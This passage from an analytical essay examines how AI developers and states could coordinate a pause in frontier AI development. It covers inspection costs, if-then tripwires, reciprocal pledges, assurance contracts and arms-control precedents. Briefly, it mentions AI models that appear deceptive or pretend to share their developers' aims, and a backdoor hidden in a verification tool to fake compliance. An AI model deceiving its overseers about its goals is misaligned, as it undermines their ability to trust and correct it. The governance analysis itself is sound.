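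It could show competitors whether a particular model had passed a test, but not whether the developer had left out another model. To rule that out, an auditor would have to account for all the developer's computing, including any chips it rented elsewhere. Inspectors face the same problem between countries.

Developers may also have less time. In Gan's model, two sides with equal capability and compute can't sustain a pause if a six-month lead is decisive and monitoring costs the same as before. If only a 12-month lead is decisive, the pause can last until month 12.4. Closely matched companies would need faster or cheaper checks than a leader and a distant follower. Resident auditors might provide them, since they would already be on the premises when a forbidden project began.

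### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan's model counts only the cost of carrying out monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard that cost as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. They argue that the real obstacle is what else inspectors learn while checking for cheating. An agreement must make each side transparent enough for the other to detect cheating, but not so transparent that the other can use the information to attack it or gain a military advantage. If no level of transparency meets both conditions, the two sides arm, although both would prefer not to.

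In their model, if openness had no military value to the other side, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state could be open enough that its rival was certain to notice any arming at once, and the rival would then be no worse off than without an agreement. On this view, the fear of secret cheating does not explain why arms control fails, because states could remove the secrecy if doing so were safe.

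Inspection lowers T for the side being inspected but may raise it for the side that inspects. If what a side learned from inspections raised the value of a breakout in Gan's example from 3.2 to 4.0, deterring it would take a 50 per cent chance of detection instead of 32 per cent. That would require 0.0578 findings per month at the start of the pause, slightly more than the 0.0556 that either side would accept, so there would be no agreement.

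Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide banned weapons, and to the security office that was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at these sites, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The inspections threatened the regime without reassuring its enemies, and they contributed to the 2003 war.

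Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst where inspectors must look closely and where other secrets lie nearby. AI seems to require close inspection, since the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. Whether other secrets lie nearby depends on the site. Private companies own most data centres, which should make inspection less threatening than at a military base, but the centres contain valuable models and code, and some may also serve armies or intelligence agencies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even a visit to count chips could reveal how a site protects itself, and that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool and use it to fake compliance.

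*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that suitable preparation could make verifying AI agreements as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, where inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design. Nearly all states also disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. They should lose even less by disclosing the locations of their largest data centres, since satellites can see them anyway.

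*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. This limit would expose fewer sites, but it would be a poor safeguard if developers could train a large model across many small clusters, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

Harack proposes using code to do the inspecting. Both sides can read the code in advance, and it can be written to delete everything except the result, whereas nobody can guarantee that a human inspector will forget what they saw. As they ran, a country's chips would produce digital fingerprints of the data, which identify the data without revealing them. The country would later bring the data to a neutral data centre under joint guard. There, the fingerprints would prove that the data were genuine, and agreed tests would report only whether the work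 had followed the rules. The tests could also stay secret, so that the inspected country could not prepare for them.

Recent Nvidia chips already provide parts of this through confidential computing, which Harack considers probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to withstand the United States or China, and a version that could protect state secrets would take a few more years.

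A third party could also inspect each side and tell the other only whether it was complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the conflict in principle. In practice, both sides would have to believe the inspector was competent and impartial, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that the inspectors sent there were impartial.

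## How do conditional pledges work, and what makes them credible?

Inspectors can't confirm that a rival has stopped until it has, so verification doesn't settle who should stop first. A conditional pledge can avoid this problem because it lets a developer or government promise restraint without promising to go first or to hold back alone. Proposals for a "conditional pause" set different conditions, and each condition removes a different doubt.

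| Design | When restraint begins | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | When a model shows a specified dangerous capability | What a developer plans to do on meeting the danger | Whether rivals will stop at the same point |
| Reciprocal pledge | When specified others restrain themselves | Whether a developer will have to hold back alone | Who will start |
| Assurance contract | When enough parties have signed | Who will start | Whether the signers will keep to it |
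| Limited unilateral pause | When one party chooses; it ends if nobody follows | Whether anyone is willing to start | Whether anyone will follow |

### Stopping at a tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have protective measures Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or further development if those measures are not ready. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them. Karnofsky found similar promises in the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by 2024.

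In Karnofsky's main example, the "tripwire" is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one, with a substantial chance of success. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if it reliably withholds such advice from a determined user, and must store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model, and would probably have to pause development once it saw warning signs.

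It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. Testers can't give amateurs the model and see whether they manage to build and release the weapon. They mostly use much easier tasks, such as questions about biology, since a model that fails those is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. But a model may do badly on a test when it would do better with different prompts or more tools, or do well only because it has memorized similar problems. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer that makes the protective measures compulsory when a model seems close to the tripwire.

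People who disagree about when the danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can sign the same if-then commitment. Those who expect it soon get protection, and those who doubt it expect to do little more than run tests. Such a commitment could help the two rivals considered earlier, who were in different games because one put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other at 20. If both found the same dangerous capability in their own models, their estimates might move closer together just when the commitment required a pause.

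Each developer would still be unsure whether the other would stop. If every developer has the same tripwire, the leader loses only its lead by stopping, because the others must stop at the same point until they have the protective measures ready. If one capable rival has no tripwire, the leader stops alone and gets the payoff S. A commitment by a single company is therefore a promise to pause unilaterally later, when the prize will be closer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty between states, which could give them all the same tripwire.

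*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers triggers that someone might have chosen in 2020. One was AI that seems deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, and the post concludes that companies should pause. The test is a little unfair, because it picks the triggers in hindsight and nobody had promised to act on them. But a developer could easily get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed it, and then decide that its own trigger had meant something else. A commitment is therefore more credible if somebody outside the company judges whether the model has reached the trigger.

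Developers may also be tempted to cross an agreed tripwire. The student groups that Barrett and Dannenberg studied proposed targets for themselves but still gave far too little when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe. Developers who have agreed to stop at a certain test score may likewise suspect that the real danger lies somewhat beyond it and that one more step is probably safe. But everyone can recognize that step as a violation, which helps if the others can respond.

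Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) for "building the brakes", which means that societies should create the option of restraint in case stronger evidence shows that they need it. Such preparation matters for any tripwire. If verifying rules about data centres takes five years of work, as Harack and colleagues estimate, a model could reach the tripwire long before anyone could check that its developer's rivals had stopped.

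### Five developers waiting for each other

A reciprocal pledge depends on what others do. For example, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Those who make such a pledge avoid holding back alone, as long as they can see what the others are doing. But if everyone makes one, they may all wait for someone else to start.

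Suppose five developers would all like to pause together, but differ in how many others must pause before they do.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is willing to start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All five pause |
| A needs one other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Nobody pauses |

Suppose five developers, A to E, pledge to pause once enough others have paused. B requires one other, C requires two, and so on up to E, which requires four. If A is willing to pause first, B follows, then C, D and E. But if A also requires one other, A and B wait for each other, and C, D and E wait for at least two others. All five then keep racing, even though none has broken its pledge.

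B, C, D and E are the same in both rows, and A has become only slightly more cautious. Yet someone who saw only the results would probably conclude that the developers in the top row cared about safety and those in the bottom row did not. It is therefore risky to infer what developers want from the fact that none of them has paused.

### Activating the pledges together

An assurance contract removes the need for anyone to go first. Each developer signs a pledge stating how many others must join it. Pledges take effect only when the organizer can form a group large enough to meet every member's condition, and then all the pledges in that group take effect at once. Crowdfunding works similarly, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target, and many treaties enter into force only after enough countries have ratified them.

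With such a contract, all five developers pause even if A requires at least one other to pause, because each has four others pausing. They would all pause even if each required all four others to do so. If one developer refuses to sign, the outcome depends heavily on which one it is.

| Who refuses, when A needs one other | Who pauses |
|---|---|
| A | Nobody |
| B | Nobody |
| C | A and B |
| D | A, B and C |
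| E | A, B, C and D |

If A refuses, E no longer has four others and drops out. That leaves D with only two, so D drops out, and then C and B follow. If E refuses, the other four can go ahead. Losing one of the companies that are easiest to persuade would therefore do far more damage than losing the hardest, though an organizer might be tempted to spend most of the time on the hardest.

The contract also changes how much confidence a developer needs in the other side before it commits to restraint. In the threshold model with two sides, W = 1, D = 9 and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a side choosing without a contract should restrain only if it is at least 44 per cent confident that the other will. If it signs a contract that needs both signatures, it gets 0 if the other signs and both keep their word, and −1.8 if the other refuses and both race. If it refuses to sign, it gets −1.8 in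 either case. So a side that trusts the other to keep a signed contract should sign, however unlikely it thinks the other is to sign.

But the same reasoning applies in a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 5 per cent, racing together is worth −0.45 and restraining together is worth 0, so both sides have reason to sign. Once the contract takes effect, though, either side can get 0.5 by cheating. A signature therefore can't show whether the signer is in a stag hunt, or even whether it intends to comply. A signer would have no reason to cheat if inspectors were certain to catch it and it would then lose a deposit of more than 0.5. If inspectors had only an even chance of catching it, the deposit would have to be more than 1.

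A contract that can go ahead without everyone can also give each party a reason to stay out. If A, B, C and D will pause anyway, E can race against four rivals that have stopped. E would rather join them if the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, but would rather race if they are those of a prisoner's dilemma. In the second case, the organizer might make the whole contract depend on E's signature. If the contract depends on all five signatures, no party can gain by staying out, but any one of them can veto the pause.

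### What happened when pledges were binding

Economists have tested a similar arrangement with money. In *The binary conditional contribution mechanism*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let each player pledge to contribute to a common project if at least k players contributed in total.

Suppose five players can each contribute €1, and each contribution pays every player, including the giver, 40 cents. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because givers always get back less from their own contribution than it costs them. A single contributor loses 60 cents and two contributors lose 20 cents each, but three gain 20 cents each and five gain €1 each. A player who promises to contribute only if at least three players do in total can't end up worse off than if nobody had contributed. Reischmann and Oechssler call such a promise "unexploitable".

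They prove that if players choose only unexploitable promises, and change them when they see a way to do better, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Such an outcome can fall short of full cooperation. In the example, an outcome with three contributors and two free riders is also efficient, since the free riders get €1.20 each and would get only €1 if everyone contributed.

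In laboratory experiments with repeated play, all the stable outcomes matched the theory, and people contributed significantly more often than in ordinary voluntary giving. Both results held whether everyone valued the project equally and knew it, or had different, private valuations. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) extended the idea beyond yes-or-no contributions in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*. This version would suit pacing better because developers can slow down by different amounts.

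These experiments are good evidence that conditional promises can overcome the problem of who goes first, but much weaker evidence that developers would keep such promises, because the rules of the experiment enforced every promise. For AI, the nearest equivalents to that enforcement would be a law that came into force in all the relevant countries at once, or chips that blocked forbidden jobs, and both depend on governments.

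People often cooperate on the condition that others do, even when nothing binds them. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, note extensive experimental evidence that many participants give more when they believe others are giving more. Reciprocal pledges therefore match a common habit, but people who expect little from others also tend to give little.

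### Pausing alone for a limited time

If nobody can organize a contract, one party can end the waiting by pausing alone and resuming development if the others do not join. In the repeated dilemma from earlier (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1, S = 0, and a discount factor of 0.8), two sides that each wait for the other will race forever and each get a discounted total of 5. One of them could instead restrain for two rounds and continue only if the other has joined by the second.

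If the other side joins, the side that pauses first gets 0 in the opening round and 3 in every round after that, which is worth 12. If the other side keeps racing, the first side gets 0 for two rounds and then 1 in every round, which is worth 3.2. Compared with both sides racing throughout, the first side risks losing 1.8 for a chance to gain 7, so pausing makes sense if the chance that the other side joins is above about 20 per cent. The other side also does better by joining, which gives it 17, than by exploiting the pause for two rounds, which gives it 12.2.

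This risk may be smaller for a leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm slightly ahead of its rival lost about 1.5 per cent by slowing down alone, while joint pacing raised profits by 16 per cent. With those figures, a roughly 9 per cent chance that the rival would follow is enough to make slowing down worthwhile. The risk is greater for a developer level with its rivals, because they may keep any lead they gain while it waits.

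### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started an argument about such pauses with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop whether or not others do, and that worried employees should quit. He defines it as having no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

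Alexander does want restraint. In a later reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog, a supporter of a mutual pause with China grows exasperated at an opponent who keeps mistaking it for a unilateral one.

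The disagreement is about what to do while a global pause remains unlikely. As Mowshowitz summarizes the argument, Alexander calls efforts towards a global pause "Plan A" and everything else "Plan C". Plan A is better but will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome comes from Plan C. Plan C needs companies that take the danger seriously, and persuading those companies to stop would wreck it. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, agrees, arguing that leading companies can take precautions only while they have a lead, and that if they paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

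Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a limited pause in which a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on new capabilities. The company moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. This plan falls outside Alexander's definition of SURA, so he and Irving disagree less about it than their titles suggest.

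The five-developer example helps show what remains in dispute. If A and B each need only one other developer to pause, A can bring in everybody by pausing alone. If B needed two others, A would pause, wait and then resume with a smaller lead, but a contract would still bring in all five. A lone pause therefore depends on finding a second developer nearly as willing to pause as the first, while a contract depends on getting rivals to sign before any of them has paused.

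Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to agree to a conditional pause than simply to pause. A conditional pause requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about others' strategies, which they seldom do, but a company that pauses alone can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects. Irving seems right about starting a pause, but the ambiguity returns when the company has to decide whether anyone has followed. A company with a reciprocal pledge keeps racing by default while it is unsure about its rivals, whereas one that has already paused can stay paused until it knows more, unless it has set a fixed end date.

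In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says that the failure of a bargain doesn't justify demanding that the better side surrender. For example, he would welcome a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, but does not think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would presumably arrest the citizens too.

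Both comparisons leave out how much the danger falls when one racer drops out, which matters a great deal. In the threshold model it does not fall, since the rival builds the AI anyway, and a side that stops alone only gives up its chance of winning. That supports Alexander. But if the risk is 20 per cent with two racers and 5 per cent with one, a side with W = 1 and D = 9 does better to stop even if its rival never will, as an earlier example showed. Decker expects that the risk would rise if the careful companies dropped out, which would make stopping alone even worse than the threshold model implies.

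Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. But he accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A is the best plan but probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. Mowshowitz concedes that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C. He expects reasonable forms to help on balance, but is unsure. He also thinks the two camps differ less in practice than they seem to.

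In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. As he describes it, safety-minded companies widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He argues that this fails Alexander's own earlier test of whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way. Many companies and countries believe they are the responsible ones, and if all of them followed Plan C, they would all race.

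A reciprocal pledge does better on Buterin's test, because if everyone were willing to pause when others did, a pause would at least be possible. Plan C also has its own assurance problem. Its members would have to trust one another near the end of the race, when a secret advance would be most valuable, and they could pause only for as long as they kept their lead over the nearest outsider. Alexander accepts that they might fail to arrange the pause. If they intend to try, they have good reason to sign a contract well beforehand.

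### Pausing first as a signal to China

The AI Futures Project would apply the limited pause to a whole country. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the offer is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to get an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. The group thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require international coordination.

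A pause might convince a rival that would not believe a promise, because the government that pauses gives something up. Suppose China would restrain itself only after seeing the United States pause, and let W = 1 and D = 9 in the threshold model. An American government that put the risk at 20 per cent would value the change from joint racing to joint restraint at 1.8. One that put the risk at 5 per cent, and planned to resume racing once China had stopped, would value China's restraint at 0.95. If pausing first meant a loss of between 0.95 and 1.8 for either government, only the one that sincerely intended joint restraint would pause.

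That is a lot to give up to send a signal, since winning the whole race is worth 1 in this example. The United States would give up far less by pausing for a few weeks, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a trick. They might also doubt that the United States had really paused. An opening pause would therefore be more persuasive if the United States invited inspectors to watch it, and if restarting took long enough for China to respond.

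### What a pledge has to specify

A promise to "pause if others do" is too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer that made it has kept it. A usable pledge for the five developers would need at least the following details, though the dates and numbers are only illustrative.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Parties | A, B, C, D and E |
| Conduct covered | No training of more capable models, and no experiments aimed at building them |
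| Evidence | A monthly report from an agreed auditor on all of each signer's computing |
| Start date | 1 March for every signer, if at least four have signed by 1 February |
| Exit | After a year, or earlier if the auditor confirms a breach or an outsider catches up |

What a pledge achieves can depend heavily on the conduct it covers, so two developers who both announce a "pause" could be promising very different things. In the AI Futures Project's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A rule that companies wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research would do more, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks if they kept to it throughout.

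A pledge can also cost less than its opponents assume. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that a pause on training new models would let people keep using the existing ones. Developers would then keep most of their income, which raises R. Irving would let the company that starts choose its own definition and bring it closer to other companies' actions over time. This helps a company start, but rivals with reciprocal pledges need to know in advance which definition would count.

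The pledges should all take effect on the same date. If each pledge requires the others to have paused already, every party will still be waiting for someone else to go first. The parties could also combine a contract with a tripwire, so that all the signers stop when any one of them builds a model with a specified capability. They would avoid a pause that might prove unnecessary, and the leader would not have to stop alone. But the leader would have to report its own discovery, and it would have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

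An exit clause lets signers leave when another cheats, so they don't risk getting S for as long as the pledge lasts. But if they can leave at the first suspicion, a mistake may end the pause. Suppose an auditor checks five signers every month and has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly accusing each of them. The chance of at least one false accusation within a year is then about 70 per cent. If the pause ended only when a second, independent check with the same error rate agreed, the chance of ending it by mistake would fall to about 2 per cent. However, the second check would take time and let more real breaches through, and it wouldn't be worth adding if it used up the response window.

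The parties also need to agree on the conditions for resuming development after a successful pause. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to organize between countries, because their experts might have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge whether a new system was safe. Governments could agree to halt first and work out green-lighting later, but Carlsmith warns that they might need to do so quite quickly if the halt did not stop all development or could not last long.

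## When has conditional restraint held between rivals before?

Governments have made reciprocal pledges on nuclear tests, biological weapons, missiles and pollution. Some of these pledges lasted decades. One never took effect, and the Soviet Union decided to break another before signing it.

### A reciprocal pause on nuclear tests

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew alarmed about the fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally, putting pressure on the United States to follow (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). But first, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out which tests they could detect. They concluded that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions as small as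 one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three carried out a last round of tests in September and October. The pause then lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It held without inspectors for 34 months, almost as long as the pause in Gan's model.

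Meanwhile, the three governments tried to negotiate a permanent ban. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. They first asked for 20 visits a year and eventually considered five or six, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. Khrushchev, who had greatly exaggerated the number of weapons he could deliver, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict, in which the inspections that would reassure one side would expose the other.

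The moratorium ended when Khrushchev resumed testing openly, not in secret, on 1 September 1961, under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy resumed underground testing about two weeks later and atmospheric testing the following spring, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev is unlikely to have expected the United States to hold back for long. Presumably he either preferred renewed testing by both sides to a continued pause, as players do in a deadlock game, or thought a head start of a few months was worth having. Better inspections would not have changed his decision in either case.

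American officials disagreed about which game they were in. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the country would be safer with a test ban than without one, so he ranked R above P. The heads of the armed forces argued that only a vigorous test programme could keep American weapons superior, which suggests they preferred P to R.

In August 1962, according to the IAEA, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice between a complete ban on nuclear tests, with inspections, and a ban without inspections that allowed underground tests. A year later, the three governments signed a treaty based on the second option. It ended their atmospheric tests, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere for years. But Burr and Montford point out that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because underground testing became routine.

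### A ban without inspectors

The United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban them. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. Cross (2021) reports that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections anyway. The resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, allows germs and toxins in quantities that have a peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory that grows anthrax is violating it depends partly on what the anthrax is for.

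At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, as well as factories that could begin producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In October 1989, nearly 18 years after the decision, the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

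This may have been a failure of assurance. In the late 1960s, American agencies began feeding the Soviet Union false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme, and continued for a time after the real programme had ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that the reports may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped. If so, Soviet leaders could have preferred mutual restraint, as players in a stag hunt do, and armed out of fear. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false reports had not affected the Soviet decision to arm. He adds that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the reports, but that is weak evidence about a choice made in 1971.

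Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds several motives for the Soviet programme. Generals wanted to match any new American technology, and leading biologists told the Politburo that the United States was already developing such weapons. The biologists were less interested in weapons than in money for genetic engineering, and they knew a military argument was the best way to get it. Zilinskas also thinks the generals hoped for superiority from weapons that no rival knew about or could defend against, and expected to keep the programme secret. These last two motives fit a prisoner's dilemma better than a stag hunt, because they make it attractive to arm while others hold back.

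The United States seems to have been in neither game, because it had decided to give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. It therefore couldn't credibly threaten to resume its program, so the Soviet Union risked little by cheating. This is a discouraging precedent for the proposal that the United States pause AI development first to show China it is sincere.

### Counting missiles

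In 1979, NATO responded to new Soviet missiles by agreeing to deploy American ones in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both. The talks eventually produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both countries could still put missiles with those ranges on ships and aircraft, which made the ban easier to accept.

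Both sides first declared what they had, and inspectors checked the declarations at 31 American and 133 Soviet facilities. They also visited at short notice, and each side could keep up to 30 of them permanently at a former missile plant in the other country. By May 1991, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Over 13 years, the Americans carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540.

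The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. Russia then began secretly developing a forbidden missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, according to American intelligence findings in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The timing suggests that the inspections had deterred Russia, but Russia's interests may also have changed, and inspectors who concentrated on declared sites might have missed a new missile built elsewhere.

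Russia used an exemption in the treaty to disguise the project. It first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia has always denied this.

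American officials noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, and in 2014 they publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. James Mattis, then awaiting confirmation as defence secretary, had said in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", but that tolerating it could undermine other agreements. President Trump also noted that the treaty did not bind China (Congressional Research Service, 2019). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019), neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump announced his plan to leave.

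When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, both governments evidently preferred joint restraint to joint deployment, and inspections reduced the temptation to hide missiles. By 2019, when the treaty ended, the United States and Russia seem to have been close to deadlock, where both sides prefer joint deployment.

### An ozone treaty that penalized outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in aerosols and refrigerators that destroy the ozone layer. It worked like an assurance contract. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol would take effect once at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. The earliest possible date was 1 January 1989, and PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) records that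 it took effect that day.

The United States did not need assurance, though. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces the government's estimates of the costs and benefits to the country, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts (P) | – | – | 0 |
| The United States acts alone (S) | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Everyone acts (R) | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

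S is far above P here, so restraint was the best reply even to countries that did nothing. Sunstein concludes that the protocol did not present a prisoner's dilemma. For the same reason, it was not a stag hunt for the United States either. But acting alone would mainly have delayed the damage. The estimated global ozone loss by 2100 was 50 per cent without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the agreement.

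Other governments saw less to gain. Britain, which earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs and wanted to protect the producer Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted deep cuts. India, which was planning to expand production, at first refused to join. The protocol changed these incentives by banning trade in CFCs and products containing them between members and outsiders. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank until staying out made little sense. Rich countries also paid the costs of poorer members.

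Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose its trade ban. Outsiders believed the threat because the ban would also protect members by stopping production from moving abroad. *Earth stewardship* cites this threat as an example of turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem like the stag hunt. The treaty's designers therefore seem to have created that game themselves for the reluctant countries. Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent by the time Sunstein wrote.

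### An offer that nobody took up

In spring 2007, European Union leaders agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries committed to what the Council of the EU called "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately" (Oireachtas, 2007). Three years later, the European Commission (2010) still described the higher target as a conditional offer, and the EU never adopted it.

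Governments could check one another's emissions from national inventories, but they had no agreed way to decide which cuts were comparable. Barrett notes that in 2005 the EU's emissions were already almost 8 per cent below their 1990 level, partly because former communist economies had restructured, while American emissions were 16 per cent above theirs. To reach 30 per cent below 1990, the EU would have had to cut its 2005 emissions by 24 per cent and the United States by 40 per cent, so an American could call the targets grossly unequal even if a European called them equal.

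Clearer wording would probably not have been enough. Barrett describes two earlier European offers with more definite terms. In 1992, the European Community proposed a carbon tax if other rich countries adopted the same one. Before the 1997 Kyoto climate conference, it proposed a 15 per cent cut in emissions if they matched it. The other countries refused both times, so Europe dropped the tax and settled for an 8 per cent cut.

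Sunstein suggests that the United States was so hard to persuade because some of the most influential analyses found that it would lose by complying with the Kyoto Protocol even if every other party complied. Those analyses may have been wrong, but officials who believed them were in deadlock, so they had little to gain from a reciprocal pledge.

### What separates the cases

| Case | What restraint cost | How soon others could see a breach | How precise the terms were |
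|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | A lot, in the view of both militaries | At once in the atmosphere; perhaps never for small underground tests | Clear about conduct, vague about how long it would last |
| Biological weapons | Little for the United States; hoped-for superiority for the Soviet Union | About 18 years | Dependent on purpose |
| INF Treaty | Moderate, since missiles at sea and in the air remained legal | About three years or more for the 9M729 | Very precise, with a loophole for tests |
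| Montreal Protocol | Little for the United States | From production and trade figures | Very precise |
| EU offer | A lot for the United States | From emissions inventories | Vague |

The two most successful agreements had precise terms and required sacrifices governments could bear. But five cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, especially since the Montreal Protocol combined low compliance costs with trade penalties and payments to poorer countries. Precision alone wasn't enough, since the more precise European offers also failed.

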